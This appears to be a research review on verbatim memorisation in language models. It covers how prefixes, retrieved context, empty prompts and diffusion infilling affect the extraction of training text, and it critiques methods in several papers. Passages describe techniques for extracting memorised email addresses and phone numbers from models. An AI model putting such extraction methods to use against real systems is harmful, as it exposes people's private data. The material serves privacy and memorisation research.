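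These models still learned a good deal about the repeated text, though not enough to recite it by greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues also reported perplexity, the inverse of the average probability that a model gives to each correct token. For the largest model, perplexity fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 1 in 82 to better than 1 in 4. The excerpts in each group were selected at random from the same collection, so repetition is the obvious reason for the change. As a defence, the method prevents recitation from the tested prompts but does not keep the text out of the weights.

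The offset effect may be weaker in models trained on ordinary data. In the main experiment, each excerpt began at the start of a segment whenever it appeared in training. On the web, copies of a popular text are surrounded by different material, so they tend to begin at different points in their segments, and a passage with many such copies probably has many usable triggers. Cooper and colleagues tested prefixes from all over *The Da Vinci Code* and found that some of the text was still extractable.

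### Putting other text in front

People seldom give a model a bare prefix. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt. These documents could reduce recitation, because they give the model other text to draw on.

Satvaty and colleagues tested this with about 50,000 passages from the web portion of the Pile. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon with seven or eight billion parameters. For each passage, they calculated the probability of a 32-token suffix given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by the most similar document in a collection of 67,655, and the prefix preceded by the least similar document. They counted a suffix as exposed if its log probability was above −16.

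The table shows what happened when Satvaty and colleagues added the most similar document. The last three columns can be calculated from the totals and overlaps they report.

| Model | Prefix length | Exposed with prefix alone | Still exposed | No longer exposed | Newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
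| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

Most suffixes stayed exposed, and the proportion rose with prefix length. For Llama, it was 76% with 32-token prefixes and 96% with 128-token prefixes. Satvaty and colleagues describe a stable core of suffixes that remain exposed in every condition and a boundary of others whose exposure changes between conditions.

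The number of exposed suffixes can stay the same even when the suffixes themselves change. With 32-token prefixes, Falcon had 44 exposed suffixes both with and without the added document, but seven of the 44 exposed with the document were not exposed without it. An auditor who tested only bare prefixes would have missed those seven.

Satvaty and colleagues conclude that added text hides more suffixes than it exposes. This held for Llama and OLMo with 32-token prefixes, but with 128-token prefixes the added document exposed more suffixes than it hid in both models. Retrieval therefore offers little protection against someone who already has a long prefix.

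Nearly all the changes involved suffixes that were already close to the threshold. A suffix that scores −15 stops being exposed if its score falls by just over one, whereas a suffix that scores −1 has to fall by 15, and the added text rarely changed a score that much. One of the exceptions was a Llama suffix, a piece of standard text from a business directory, which scored −2.9 after its prefix alone, a probability of about 6%. Its prefix began with an unrelated personal advertisement and ended with a phrase about "factors". Adding a question about plotting the results of a factor analysis lowered the score to −49.6, a probability of practically zero.

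Added text could also make a suffix more likely. Llama gave a continuation of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion after the poem's opening lines alone. The probability rose to about 1 in 6,700 when the poem came after retrieved text that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence, although the model's memory of the poem had not changed.

A document's relevance made some difference, mainly when the prefix was short. For Llama with 32-token prefixes, replacing the least similar document with the most similar one reduced a suffix's probability by about 70% in the median case. With 128-token prefixes, the reduction was about 4%.

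A change of format had a much larger effect than either document. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix in the user's turn of a chat and scored the suffix as the assistant's reply, measured memorisation fell substantially for every model. The chat format inserts a marker between the prefix and the suffix, which were adjacent in the training text. The marker is only a few tokens long, but it is closer to the suffix than the documents were, so its larger effect fits the importance of the nearest tokens in the other experiments.

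It is less clear how many of the exposed suffixes the models had memorised. Satvaty and colleagues assume that the passages were in the models' training data because all three families trained on text from the web, but a given page may be missing from a particular model's data. OLMo's training data is public, so a search could show whether it contains the passages.

Some of the suffixes were also easy to predict. One prefix, a complaint about a computer game, had already begun to repeat itself, and the suffix continued the repetition. Another contained error messages for lines 600 and 602 of a program, and the suffix was the same message for line 604. Suffixes like these could stay exposed in all three conditions without being memorised.

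The threshold does not solve this problem. A score of −16 corresponds to a probability of about one in nine million. Satvaty and colleagues chose it because an attacker could plausibly generate such a suffix within one to ten million attempts, and because a stricter threshold would have excluded the borderline cases they wanted to study. They found the same general pattern with thresholds from −22 to −10, but they did not test how many unseen suffixes would pass.

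Even a low false-positive rate could matter, because so few suffixes were exposed. Falcon's 44 exposed suffixes were only 0.09% of those tested with 32-token prefixes. If one in 1,000 unseen suffixes scored above −16, prediction alone would produce about 49.

Cooper and colleagues' results suggest this is a real possibility. For 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia, their threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate was about 80 times higher than Satvaty and colleagues' threshold, and the right value for 32-token suffixes would presumably be higher still. The comparison is rough because Cooper and colleagues used a larger model, different text and a decoding rule that considers only the 40 most probable tokens. For books, their thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a threshold of −16 would have been far too strict.

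The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the claim that every exposed suffix is memorised, because no one has yet tested unseen web pages with the same three kinds of prompt.

### Do longer prefixes help?

Carlini and colleagues could extract twice as many sequences with 450 tokens of context as with 50. In the previous experiment, Llama exposed 116 suffixes with 32-token prefixes and 659 with 128-token prefixes. Yet Xu and colleagues found that their two smaller models had the best recall with short prefixes from the start of an excerpt, while their largest model did about equally well with short and long ones.

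Much of this conflict comes from differences in which suffix each test used. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the suffix began where the prefix ended. With a 50-token prefix from the start of an excerpt, the models were tested on tokens 51 to 550, and with a 5,000-token prefix, they were tested on tokens 5,001 to 5,500. The smaller models were worse at reciting text from deep inside an excerpt, but this does not mean that the extra prefix tokens interfered with recall.

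If a model recites a passage perfectly under greedy decoding, prompting it with more of that passage can't make recall fail. Suppose a model is given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and recites the next 7,000 correctly. Once it has recited 950 of them, its input is the first 1,000 tokens of the excerpt, just as if a researcher had supplied them all. It must therefore continue correctly from the 1,000-token prefix too. A longer prefix can lower the score only if the model, starting from the shorter prefix, would have made a mistake before reaching the suffix that follows the longer one.

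A fair comparison keeps the suffix the same and adds earlier tokens to the prefix. For example, tokens 151 to 650 of an excerpt follow both a 50-token prefix that starts at an offset of 100 and a 150-token prefix that starts at the beginning. Xu and colleagues' models recalled a great deal from the opening but little from short prefixes with an offset. The longer prefix therefore has a clear advantage here, because its extra 100 tokens include the opening words, which are the most useful part.

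Longer prefixes also helped when they did not include the opening. This case is probably closer to Carlini and colleagues' experiment, because they chose sequences by length and number of copies, not by position in a training segment, so many of their prefixes presumably began partway through one. Xu and colleagues likewise see no contradiction between their findings and the earlier ones.

Carlini and colleagues' figures don't isolate the effect of prefix length, because they drew a separate sample of sequences for each length, although the suffix they tested was always 50 tokens. A 500-token passage that occurs hundreds of times may well be a software licence or a legal notice, whereas a 100-token passage with as many copies could be almost any kind of text. Some of the increase in recall with longer prefixes may come from this difference. Prediction without memorisation is unlikely to explain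 most of the recall they found, since a GPT-2 model of similar size that had not trained on the Pile completed only about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model that had.

The increase for Llama, from 116 to 659, is harder to interpret. Most of Satvaty and colleagues' published examples seem to begin at the top of a web page, so lengthening the prefix probably changed the suffix being tested. More context also makes text easier to predict, particularly when it is repetitive. Without a comparison using pages outside the training data, one can't tell how much of the increase comes from better recall and how much from better guesses.

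Repetition in training also affects how much a longer prompt helps. Speicher and colleagues' model needed fewer letters of context the more often the string had appeared in training. Given 50 tokens, Xu and colleagues' largest model reproduced half of the excerpts that had appeared 128 times. Extra context can add little when the model already reproduces a passage perfectly. It should help most with partly memorised passages, where the correct token is often close to being the model's top choice.

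The result also depends on the length of the suffix. A 50-token suffix mainly tests whether a model starts to recite the passage, while a 500-token suffix also tests whether it can keep going. A short prefix may be enough to start a recitation that the model can't sustain, so two researchers could test the same model with the same prefix and reach different conclusions because their suffixes differ in length.

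*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that a longer prefix can raise the probability of a memorised suffix enough to make it extractable, but that lengthening the prefix alone can't make arbitrary text extractable. If the model hasn't memorised the suffix, a longer prefix will at best improve its guess.

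## Can memorised text appear without any of its own prefix?

Most tests of recall give a model part of the passage the researcher hopes to recover, but models can also write long stretches of their training text when given no words. The text produced this way is mostly software licences, code and other text that exists in many near-identical copies.

### From no words to a training prefix

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured this in three models whose complete training data is public. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, about six trillion tokens of mostly web text. The seven-billion-parameter Comma was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile.

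The researchers built a searchable index of each collection and looked up every output in it. The standard test compares an output with one particular suffix, whereas here a match with any training document counted. They started the models off in five ways:

- with only the start token, a marker that comes before or between documents in training
- with the start token and one common word, such as "The"
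- with an everyday sentence written by volunteers for a public collection
- with a sentence from a source that resembles the training data but is not part of it
- with the first 50 tokens of a randomly chosen training document

Everyday and related sentences that occurred whole in the training data were discarded. For Dolma 3, this removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences.

Each setting has 10,000 sampled outputs of up to 256 tokens. The table shows the share of outputs that contain at least 50 consecutive tokens also found in the training data, not counting repetitive loops.

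| Model and collection searched | Start token only | One common word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |

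Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than training prefixes did, but in three of the four rows the start token alone led to at least as much copying as the training prefixes. Ordinary sentences probably reduce copying because they make a licence or a page of code an unlikely continuation.

### The propensity metric

Barmina and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training text, which they measure with training prefixes, from its propensity to do so when the input isn't designed to elicit it. They compare the two with the formula

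propensity = f_p / (f_p + f_c),

where f_c is the amount of reproduction with training prefixes and f_p is the amount with another kind of input. A score of 0.5 means that the two amounts are equal.

One of their measures of the amount of memorised text is near-verbatim recall. For each output, they retrieve training documents that share distinctive wording with it. They calculate the proportion of the output's words that lie in long, nearly identical blocks of each document, and average the results.

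OLMo 3's near-verbatim recall was 0.025 with only the start token and 0.009 with a prefix. Its propensity score is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.009), or about 0.74. Comma's recall was 0.035 with only the start token and 0.029 with a prefix, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance, and its score was 0.55. For the two kinds of sentence, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20.

The score is relative, so amounts of 0.002 and 0.004 give the same result as 0.2 and 0.4. It also depends heavily on the measure. OLMo 3 scores 0.82 if the measure counts outputs with a 50-token match, but only 0.19 if it counts outputs that match a training document from beginning to end. An output that recites a licence for 60 tokens and then departs from it counts under the first measure but not the second.

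The two settings also test different texts. The prefixes came from random documents, most of which are rare. Of the 1,000 sequences used to test Comma, 938 occur only once in its training data. Given only the start token, a model tends to write whatever is most probable overall. OLMo 3's high score therefore doesn't mean that a given passage is easier to recall without its prefix.

### What the models reproduced

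Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matching outputs for each model and setting, favouring those with the longest matches. Without a prompt, about half of Comma's long matches involved code, about half involved licence or copyright notices, and some involved both. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises or other code. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices of sales, rentals and auctions from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers.

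Code accounts for most of OLMo 3's lead in the table. About 82% of its outputs from the start token looked like code. Of the rest, 8.7% contained a 50-token match, compared with 6.3% of the non-code outputs from training prefixes.

Most of the reproduced text had several copies in the training data. The first 50 tokens of Comma's long matches occurred a median of 25 times. But 6.6% of Comma's outputs from the start token and 5.1% of those from prefixes contained a match whose first 50 tokens occurred only once. These passages may be less rare than the counts suggest, because searches for exact matches miss copies with small differences, as Huang and colleagues found. For example, a standard licence becomes a unique string once someone fills in a project's name.

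### Why a chosen passage rarely appears

The probability that a model begins a document with a particular passage is the product of two factors:

P(passage | start) = P(prefix | start) × P(suffix | start, prefix).

The standard test measures only the second factor, because the researcher supplies the prefix. Suppose a model has memorised a private email and, given its first 20 tokens, completes it with a probability of 0.9. If those 20 tokens have an average probability of 0.1 each, the model will write them without a prompt about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so the email will practically never appear. If the model has memorised a licence equally well and writes its opening once in 500 attempts, the licence will appear about 18 times in 10,000 outputs.

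Even when given a prefix, a model often fails to continue the document the prefix came from. Although 13.6% of Comma's outputs from prefixes contained a 50-token match, only 2.2% reproduced the 50 tokens that came next in the source. Most of the long matches came from other documents. Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.9% of sequences that occurred once in the training data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 sequences.

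Personal data shows the same difficulty. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave multilingual models generic requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses." They sampled 20,000 outputs for each language and type of data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. None of these was among the 527 addresses and 118 numbers that the model had completed from training prefixes.

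Luo, Chen and colleagues take the lack of overlap as further evidence that the completions were mostly inferences from clues in the prefixes, such as a person's name before an address. Many probably were, but the lack of overlap is only weak evidence of this. Even if the model had memorised all 527 addresses, generic requests might not have produced them, because each address would be very improbable without its own context.

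OLMo 3 reproduced more memorised text without prefixes than with a random sample of them. Testing such a sample therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the memorised text that an attacker could recover, although *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes prefix tests as a loose one. This is because any prompt explores only part of what a model can generate, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out.

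The same is true of a nearly empty prompt. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 outputs. More than half of the text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, was about programming or mathematics. Less than 0.2% was about law, yet these models do not necessarily perform worse than the others on legal tests. Kwon and Zou did not measure memorisation, but their results show that a model's default topics are a poor guide to what it has learned.

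### How empty is an empty prompt?

The start token contains no words, but it is still an input that the model has learned to respond to. During training, it comes just before a document, so the model learns which openings are likely to follow it.

After further training, mostly on Danish, DFM Decoder usually wrote in Danish when prompted with only the start token. Only 1.9% of its outputs from that prompt contained a long match to text in Common Pile. One common English word raised the figure to 6.5%. It also raised near-verbatim recall from 0.007 to 0.029, about the same as with a 50-token prefix. The weights were identical in both tests, so the low figure with the start token alone did not mean the model had lost the English text it had memorised.

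This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that blocking attention to the start marker barely changed recall from the opening of an excerpt, because their model could still attend to the excerpt's own words.

Even with an empty prompt, the model also has a prefix once it writes its first token, because that token becomes part of the input for the next. Generation without a prompt is therefore still recall from a prefix, but one the model samples at random.

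Unusual inputs that have nothing to do with a passage can also lead a model to reproduce training text.

These results come from base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. Kwon and Zou found that when they put their openings into a chat format, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted. Chatbot users are therefore unlikely to see the kind of output that the start token produces.

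### Cueing a passage from both sides

An ordinary language model generates from left to right, so only earlier text can cue what comes next. Diffusion language models can also use later text as a cue. They learn by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and generate by filling in hidden positions over a series of steps.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The models' original training data is not public, so they trained both models further on 10,000 sequences from the Pile, for five passes. They then took 5,000 passages of 100 tokens from these sequences, revealed 50 tokens of each and checked whether the model restored the other 50 exactly.

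| Tokens revealed | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Random 50 | 0.37% | 0.11% |

LLaDA restored the first half of a passage from the second about as often as the reverse, so it could recall text without any of its prefix, but Dream could not. Both models did best when given text from both ends of the passage. For LLaDA this held at every amount of revealed text from 30 to 70 tokens, except that at 30 tokens random positions did equally well. However, the percentages are tiny (0.41% is about 20 passages). The hidden tokens also differ from row to row, and a gap with text on both sides may simply be easier to fill.

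A test on messages from the energy company Enron gives a clearer comparison, because the hidden text was always an email address. After further training on the messages, LLaDA restored 16.3% of the addresses from the text before them and 40.5% from the text on both sides. Without that training, it restored 1.4% from the text on both sides, so guessing explains little of the result.

Later text can also help extract addresses from an ordinary model, though less directly. Llama 2 7B, trained on the same messages, produced 35.9% of the addresses from the text before them. The figure rose to about 50% when Wang and Asokan sampled 16 candidates for each address and picked the one that gave the highest probability to the whole passage, including the text after the address.

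Diffusion models also let researchers measure how much each recovered token helps a model recover the others. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) define extraction for any pattern of hidden tokens, with the usual prefix test as a special case. They trained LLaDA on Enron messages and tested it on 3,000 email addresses, counting an address as recovered if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. LLaDA recovered nine addresses when it filled in all the hidden tokens at once and 179 when it filled them in one at a time. The prompts and weights were the same, so the difference came from letting the model use the tokens it had already restored.

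In the same study, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters recovered 16 addresses from prefixes, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained the same way, recovered 213. Wang and Asokan argue that such comparisons understate what diffusion models have memorised, because these models can also use cues other than a prefix.

A model can fill a gap correctly without having memorised the text. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on different amounts of text and asked them to repair passages in which some tokens had been replaced at random. With little training data, the models repaired training passages almost perfectly and failed on new ones. As the amount of data grew, the two success rates converged. Wang and Asokan's Enron results are evidence of memorisation because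 the two rates differ: with text revealed at both ends, LLaDA recovered 6.3% of the email addresses in messages it had trained on and 0.1% of those in messages it had not.

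## Which tokens of a memorised sequence depend on the prompt?

Rewording a prompt can make a recitation fail, but this doesn't show which recited tokens depended on the prompt. Huang and colleagues looked for these tokens by changing the model's internal values at one prompt position at a time. They found that tokens later in the recitation were less likely to depend on the prompt. But this method could have missed tokens that rely on several positions at once.

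### Replacing one internal state

The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has memorised the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Given only "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of", it recites the rest of the sentence, which ends with "thank you very much". To find out whether "thank" depends on the trigger, Huang and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which works like this:

1. Run the model on the trigger and all the recited tokens before "thank", and check that it predicts "thank" next.
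2. Run it on a random text from the Pile and save the residual stream at every position and layer.
3. Run it on the first text again. At one chosen layer, overwrite the residual stream at one trigger position, such as "Dursley", with the vector saved from the same layer and position in the random text.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and see whether the model still predicts "thank".
5. Repeat with other random texts, trigger positions and layers.

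The recited words stay in the input, so a change in the prediction can't come from an earlier mistake in the recitation. The trigger can still affect the prediction through the internal states at the recited words, because those states also depend on it.

The choice of layer matters because later positions can read from the trigger at every layer. Overwriting a vector before the first layer has the same effect as swapping the token. Overwriting it at layer 9 changes only what later positions read from it afterwards, so if the prediction changes, the model was still using that position after layer 9.

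According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, an article about the same experiments, the prediction of "thank" depended on the state at "Dursley" in layer 9. The prediction of "much" depended only on "very" and "thank", which the model had just recited.

In these results, "much" depends on "thank" and "thank" depends on "Dursley", but it doesn't follow that "much" depends on "Dursley". Mueller (2024) explains why in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

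A change in the trigger can alter one token of a recitation without altering the next. Suppose a trigger makes a model write "Mr", and "Mr" makes it write "Dursley". If a different trigger makes it write "Mrs" instead, the next word may still be "Dursley". To learn whether a change in the trigger affects a later token, a researcher has to let the model generate every token in between.

### What the dependency score measures

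Huang and colleagues summarised the results for each token in two numbers. Call each combination of a trigger position and a layer a location, and let q(l) be the share of replacements at location l that stop the model from predicting the memorised token. For the token at step t of the suffix,

d_t = the highest q(l) at any location,

N_t = the number of locations where q(l) is above 0.1.

The first number, the dependency score, is the largest share of replacements at any one location that change the prediction. It runs from 0, if no replacement changes the prediction, to 1, if replacements at some location always do. If replacing "Dursley" at layer 3 changes the prediction 80% of the time and no other location has a larger effect, the score is 0.8. The second number is how many locations in the trigger the token depends on. A six-token trigger in a 12-layer model has 72 locations, one for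 each token at each layer.

The formula in Huang and colleagues' preprint is different and can't be right. The preprint defines p(l) as the share of replacements at location l after which the model still produces the memorised token, and sets the score to d = 1 − max p(l). The score would then be 0 if replacements at just one location never changed the token. But the preprint also states that the first token of a suffix always scores 1. This is because the model predicts that token directly from the last layer's vector at the last trigger position, and replacing this vector almost always changes the prediction. This makes p(l) close to 0 at that location, so the formula should use the minimum instead of the maximum.

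The printed definition of the count has the same fault. It includes only locations where p(l) is above 0.1, to leave out weak effects, which makes sense only if p(l) is the share of replacements that change the token. The heat map in Stanford AI Lab's article also shows the probability of a change, so the definitions above follow that reading.

The preprint contains another error, which could mislead readers about how rare a memorised text can be. It says the treatment models in this experiment saw each inserted sequence once in every 10 million examples, but "10M" is probably a misprint for "10K". The training runs drew on only 2 million examples, and the models came from an earlier experiment with one copy in every 50,000 or 10,000.

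### Which tokens depended on the trigger

The main test used a 160-million-parameter treatment model and 50 of the sequences inserted in its training data, some with their tokens shuffled. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 50 sequences it had memorised during ordinary training, and saw the same patterns.

The first token of each suffix necessarily depended on the trigger. The proportion of later tokens that depended on it fell as the recitation went on. Many of the tokens that didn't depend on the trigger depended grammatically on nearby text, as an object depends on the verb before it. In sequences with no clear structure, tokens depended on more of the trigger, especially its rarer tokens.

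Recited text can replace the prompt as the cue for what comes next. This helps explain how Xu and colleagues' largest model could recite 8,000 tokens from a 50-token prefix. By the 7,000th token, the context contains thousands of words of the book, so the first 50 tokens are hardly needed. Starting a recitation also seems to require more of a model than continuing one. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs* (2025) examined circuits, sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue one.

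For tokens that did depend on the trigger, an average of one trigger position still mattered at layer 4 of the small model's 12 layers. If the later positions had collected everything they needed from the trigger in the first layer or two, replacing its states at layer 4 would have changed nothing. The model therefore seems to process the trigger for several layers before it finishes using it. (The "Dursley" effect at layer 9 is no later in relative terms, because the larger model has 32 layers.)

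Huang and colleagues conclude that an abstract state, such as "a character from Harry Potter", triggers a recitation, rather than particular words. The layer results alone can't show this, because the residual stream at "Dursley" in a middle layer may still carry the word's identity along with anything more abstract, and the replacement removes both.

Rewording the prompt provides better evidence. Huang and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model altered versions of the Dursley sentence, cut off after "they were", and checked whether it produced the original ending, "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The table shows some of their examples.

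| Change to the prompt | Original ending? |
|---|---|
| "Mrs and Mr Dursley" | Yes |
| House number changed to ten | Yes |
| Privet Drive changed to Oak Street | Yes |
| Dursley changed to Slytherin and house number to twenty-one | Yes |
| Dursley changed to Weasley, and "of number four" to "residing at four" | Yes |
| Dursley changed to Weasley | No |
| Dursley changed to Kingsley | No |
| "proud" changed to "glad" | No |

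No exact phrase from the name or address seems essential. Slytherin and Weasley are names from the same books, which fits an abstract cue, and Huang and colleagues report that the model was more likely to keep reciting after related substitutions than after random ones. But some related substitutions failed. Weasley failed when the address was unchanged and worked when its wording also changed, even though the prompt with the unchanged address is closer to the original. Replacing "proud" with "glad", a near-synonym here, also failed.

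These are also hand-picked examples from a very famous sentence. They show that different wordings can trigger the same recitation, but not how often this happens or which property of the wording matters.

### Recalled or filled in?

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model memorises only some of a passage's tokens and predicts the rest. If so, it reconstructs the passage one token at a time, and different tokens can come from different processes. Dentan and colleagues adopt this view and argue that a memorised paragraph, unlike a single fact, is not encoded at one point in the model.

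This account explains why the models usually memorised longer stretches of ordinary passages than of shuffled ones. A model can predict almost none of the tokens in shuffled text, so it has to store nearly all of them. If recall only required a unique cue, the models should have memorised shuffled text at least as well as ordinary text, because its many unusual combinations of tokens should make it easy to identify.

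A token that doesn't depend on the trigger may still come from memory rather than being filled in by the model. Suppose the model has produced "number four, Privet" and the next word is "Drive". It may need only the word "Privet" to produce this, so "Drive" would have a low dependency score. But "Drive" would still come from memory, because a model that had not been trained on the book might well write "Road" or "Lane".

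A token can also depend on the trigger without the model having had to memorise it. If a passage repeats a name from its trigger, the model needs the trigger to know which name to write, but any good language model could copy it. Trigger dependence therefore doesn't show whether the model had to memorise a token, and only a control model can test that. Huang and colleagues' control model correctly predicted 25% of memorised tokens, but that figure and the dependency scores come from different samples of sequences, so we can't tell from it how many of the trigger-independent tokens the control model could have predicted.

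*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* offers another way to divide up the sources of a token.

The method in this 2025 paper applies to the steps of a model's reasoning rather than to recited passages. It gives each token separate scores for the influence of the words just before it, the model's earlier output and the prompt. To score the nearest words, it compares the model's probabilities for 20 candidate tokens with how often each candidate follows those words in the training data. A high score means that the probabilities match those frequencies, but showing that the words caused the prediction would require an intervention.

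### Moving states between models

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of a recitation relies on ordinary language ability. They gave the same trigger to the treatment and control models, then replaced the control model's internal states at the trigger with the treatment model's. If the control model then produced the memorised token, the transferred states carried enough information for it to do so.

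One model's internal states would normally be of little use in another, but these two models were trained almost identically. The test excluded the quarter of memorised tokens that the control model could already predict.

When Huang and colleagues transferred the states at the last layer, the control model produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. This mainly confirms that the method works, because by the last layer the treatment model has almost finished computing its prediction, and the control model only has to convert the transferred vector into probabilities.

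The success rate dropped as Huang and colleagues required more tokens in a row, and for four tokens it was close to zero at every layer. They take this as a sign that the memorised information is spread across tokens, but part of the drop follows from the design. After the control model writes the first token, it must process that token with its own weights, and it never learned the sequence. States transferred at the last layer can't help, because there is no later layer in which the new token could attend to them.

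Transferring states at earlier layers could help, but it did not enable the control model to produce the next four tokens either. So the trigger's states at any one layer don't seem to contain those tokens in a form that ordinary weights can use. The treatment model may need to apply its altered weights again at each new token, or the states may contain more of the sequence than the control model can use.

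To see what individual layers contribute, Huang and colleagues compared three transfers. For the MLP in layer 5, for example, they work as follows:

- **None:** the control model receives the treatment model's residual stream from layer 4 and its attention output from layer 5, but the control model's MLP still works on its own input.
- **In:** the control model's MLP also receives the treatment model's input.
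- **Out:** the control model receives the output of the treatment model's MLP instead of calculating its own.

If p_none, p_in and p_out are the success rates for the next memorised token, then

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none).

The denominator of R is the improvement from using the treatment model's MLP output. The numerator is the improvement when the control model's MLP is run on the treatment model's input. If the success rate is 20% at baseline, 50% with the control model's MLP and 70% with the treatment model's MLP output, R is 30/50, so the control model's MLP provides 60% of the benefit even though it never learned the sequence. R is meaningful only when the denominator is large enough. Huang and colleagues also calculated R for attention.

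R was above 50% for most MLP and attention layers, so in these layers the treatment model processes a memorised sequence much as a model that had never seen it would. R was around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, which suggests that these early layers store some of the memorised information.

This doesn't mean that more than half of recall comes from general language ability, because R measures what a layer does with an input that already comes from the treatment model. If the early layers have added the memorised information to that input, a later layer with the control model's weights may only need to pass it on. The control model alone would produce none of these tokens, because Huang and colleagues excluded all those it could predict.

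Another experiment supports the idea that recitation reuses ordinary processes. Huang and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter model on the inserted sequences with its attention weights frozen, so that only its MLP weights could change. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model memorised an average of 40 tokens, about 80% as many as when all its weights could change. Attention learned from general text was therefore enough for most of the recitation. When a sequence appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, however, the model could not memorise it with changes to its MLP weights alone.

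### When two cues do the same job

Like Stoehr and colleagues' single-token replacements, the dependency score can miss cues that substitute for one another. Suppose a trigger contains two such cues, a character's name and a street. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, from which it calculates probabilities. Suppose each cue adds 4 to the memorised token's logit, which would otherwise be 0, and the only other plausible next token has a logit of 3.

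| Trigger | Logit of memorised token | Probability of memorised token | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues intact | 8 | 0.99 | Memorised |
| Name replaced | 4 | 0.73 | Memorised |
| Street replaced | 4 | 0.73 | Memorised |
| Both replaced | 0 | 0.05 | Rival |

Replacing either cue leaves the prediction unchanged, so the dependency score is 0, even though the model produces the memorised token only because of the trigger.

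In a standard example of this problem from the philosophy of causation, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller argues that tests on neural networks that remove one cause at a time will systematically miss such redundant causes.

Mueller also cautions that, as of 2024, no one had demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of several causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. In the example, replacing one cue lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.73. But Huang and colleagues recorded only whether the predicted token changed, which would miss this drop. Memorised tokens are especially prone to this error because they are often much more probable than the alternatives. Measuring the change in probability as well would reveal many of the missed dependencies.

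Language models do have backup parts that hide the effect of removing others. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives a drink in a sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads help produce the right name. Removing them changed the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

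Gong and colleagues looked for the backup heads by removing the three main heads and measuring how much each remaining head's effect grew. This method identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They studied attention heads rather than positions in a trigger, so redundancy is a real possibility in recitation but their experiment doesn't show that it occurs there.

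With the altered Dursley prompts, the model recited the original ending whether the house number or the street was changed. No example changes both and keeps the name, so the address may be irrelevant, or either half of it may be enough.

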